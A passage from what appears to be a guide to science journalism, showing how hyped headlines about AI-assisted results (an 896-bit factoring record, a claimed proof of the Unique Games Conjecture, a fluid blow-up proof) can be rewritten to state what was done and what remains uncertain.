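This makes clear that the system succeeded by remembering. To complete it, one would add how many searches found nothing.

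The factoring record of September 2026 invites the headline "AI cracks the code that protects the internet". The plain facts describe persistence:

Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing software, which then factored an 896-bit number in ten days on idle graphics chips. The method is old, and anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. Keys in common use have 2,048 bits, far too many for this method.

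The last sentence does the most to prevent a false alarm. The first distinguishes the programming from the calculation, so that nobody thinks a language model guessed the factors.

For insight, take "Machine genius outsmarts computer scientists":

> An unreleased OpenAI model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of computation, and a computer has checked the result. Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made no progress on most of them.

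Here a named expert vouches for the new idea, because no program can. The rewritten version still doesn't include the claim that the model outsmarted anyone, which would require comparing the model with an equally knowledgeable rival and reporting how much computation the proof took.

Sometimes the cause is unknown, as with "AI outthinks humanity on the equations of fluids":

About 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that, in theory, a fluid can reach infinite speeds when a smooth outside force pushes it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the method came from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. So it is unclear whether the agents came up with the central idea or carried out someone else's.

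An editor short of space would probably cut the last sentence. Many readers would then take the number of agents as proof of brute force, which the evidence doesn't establish either.
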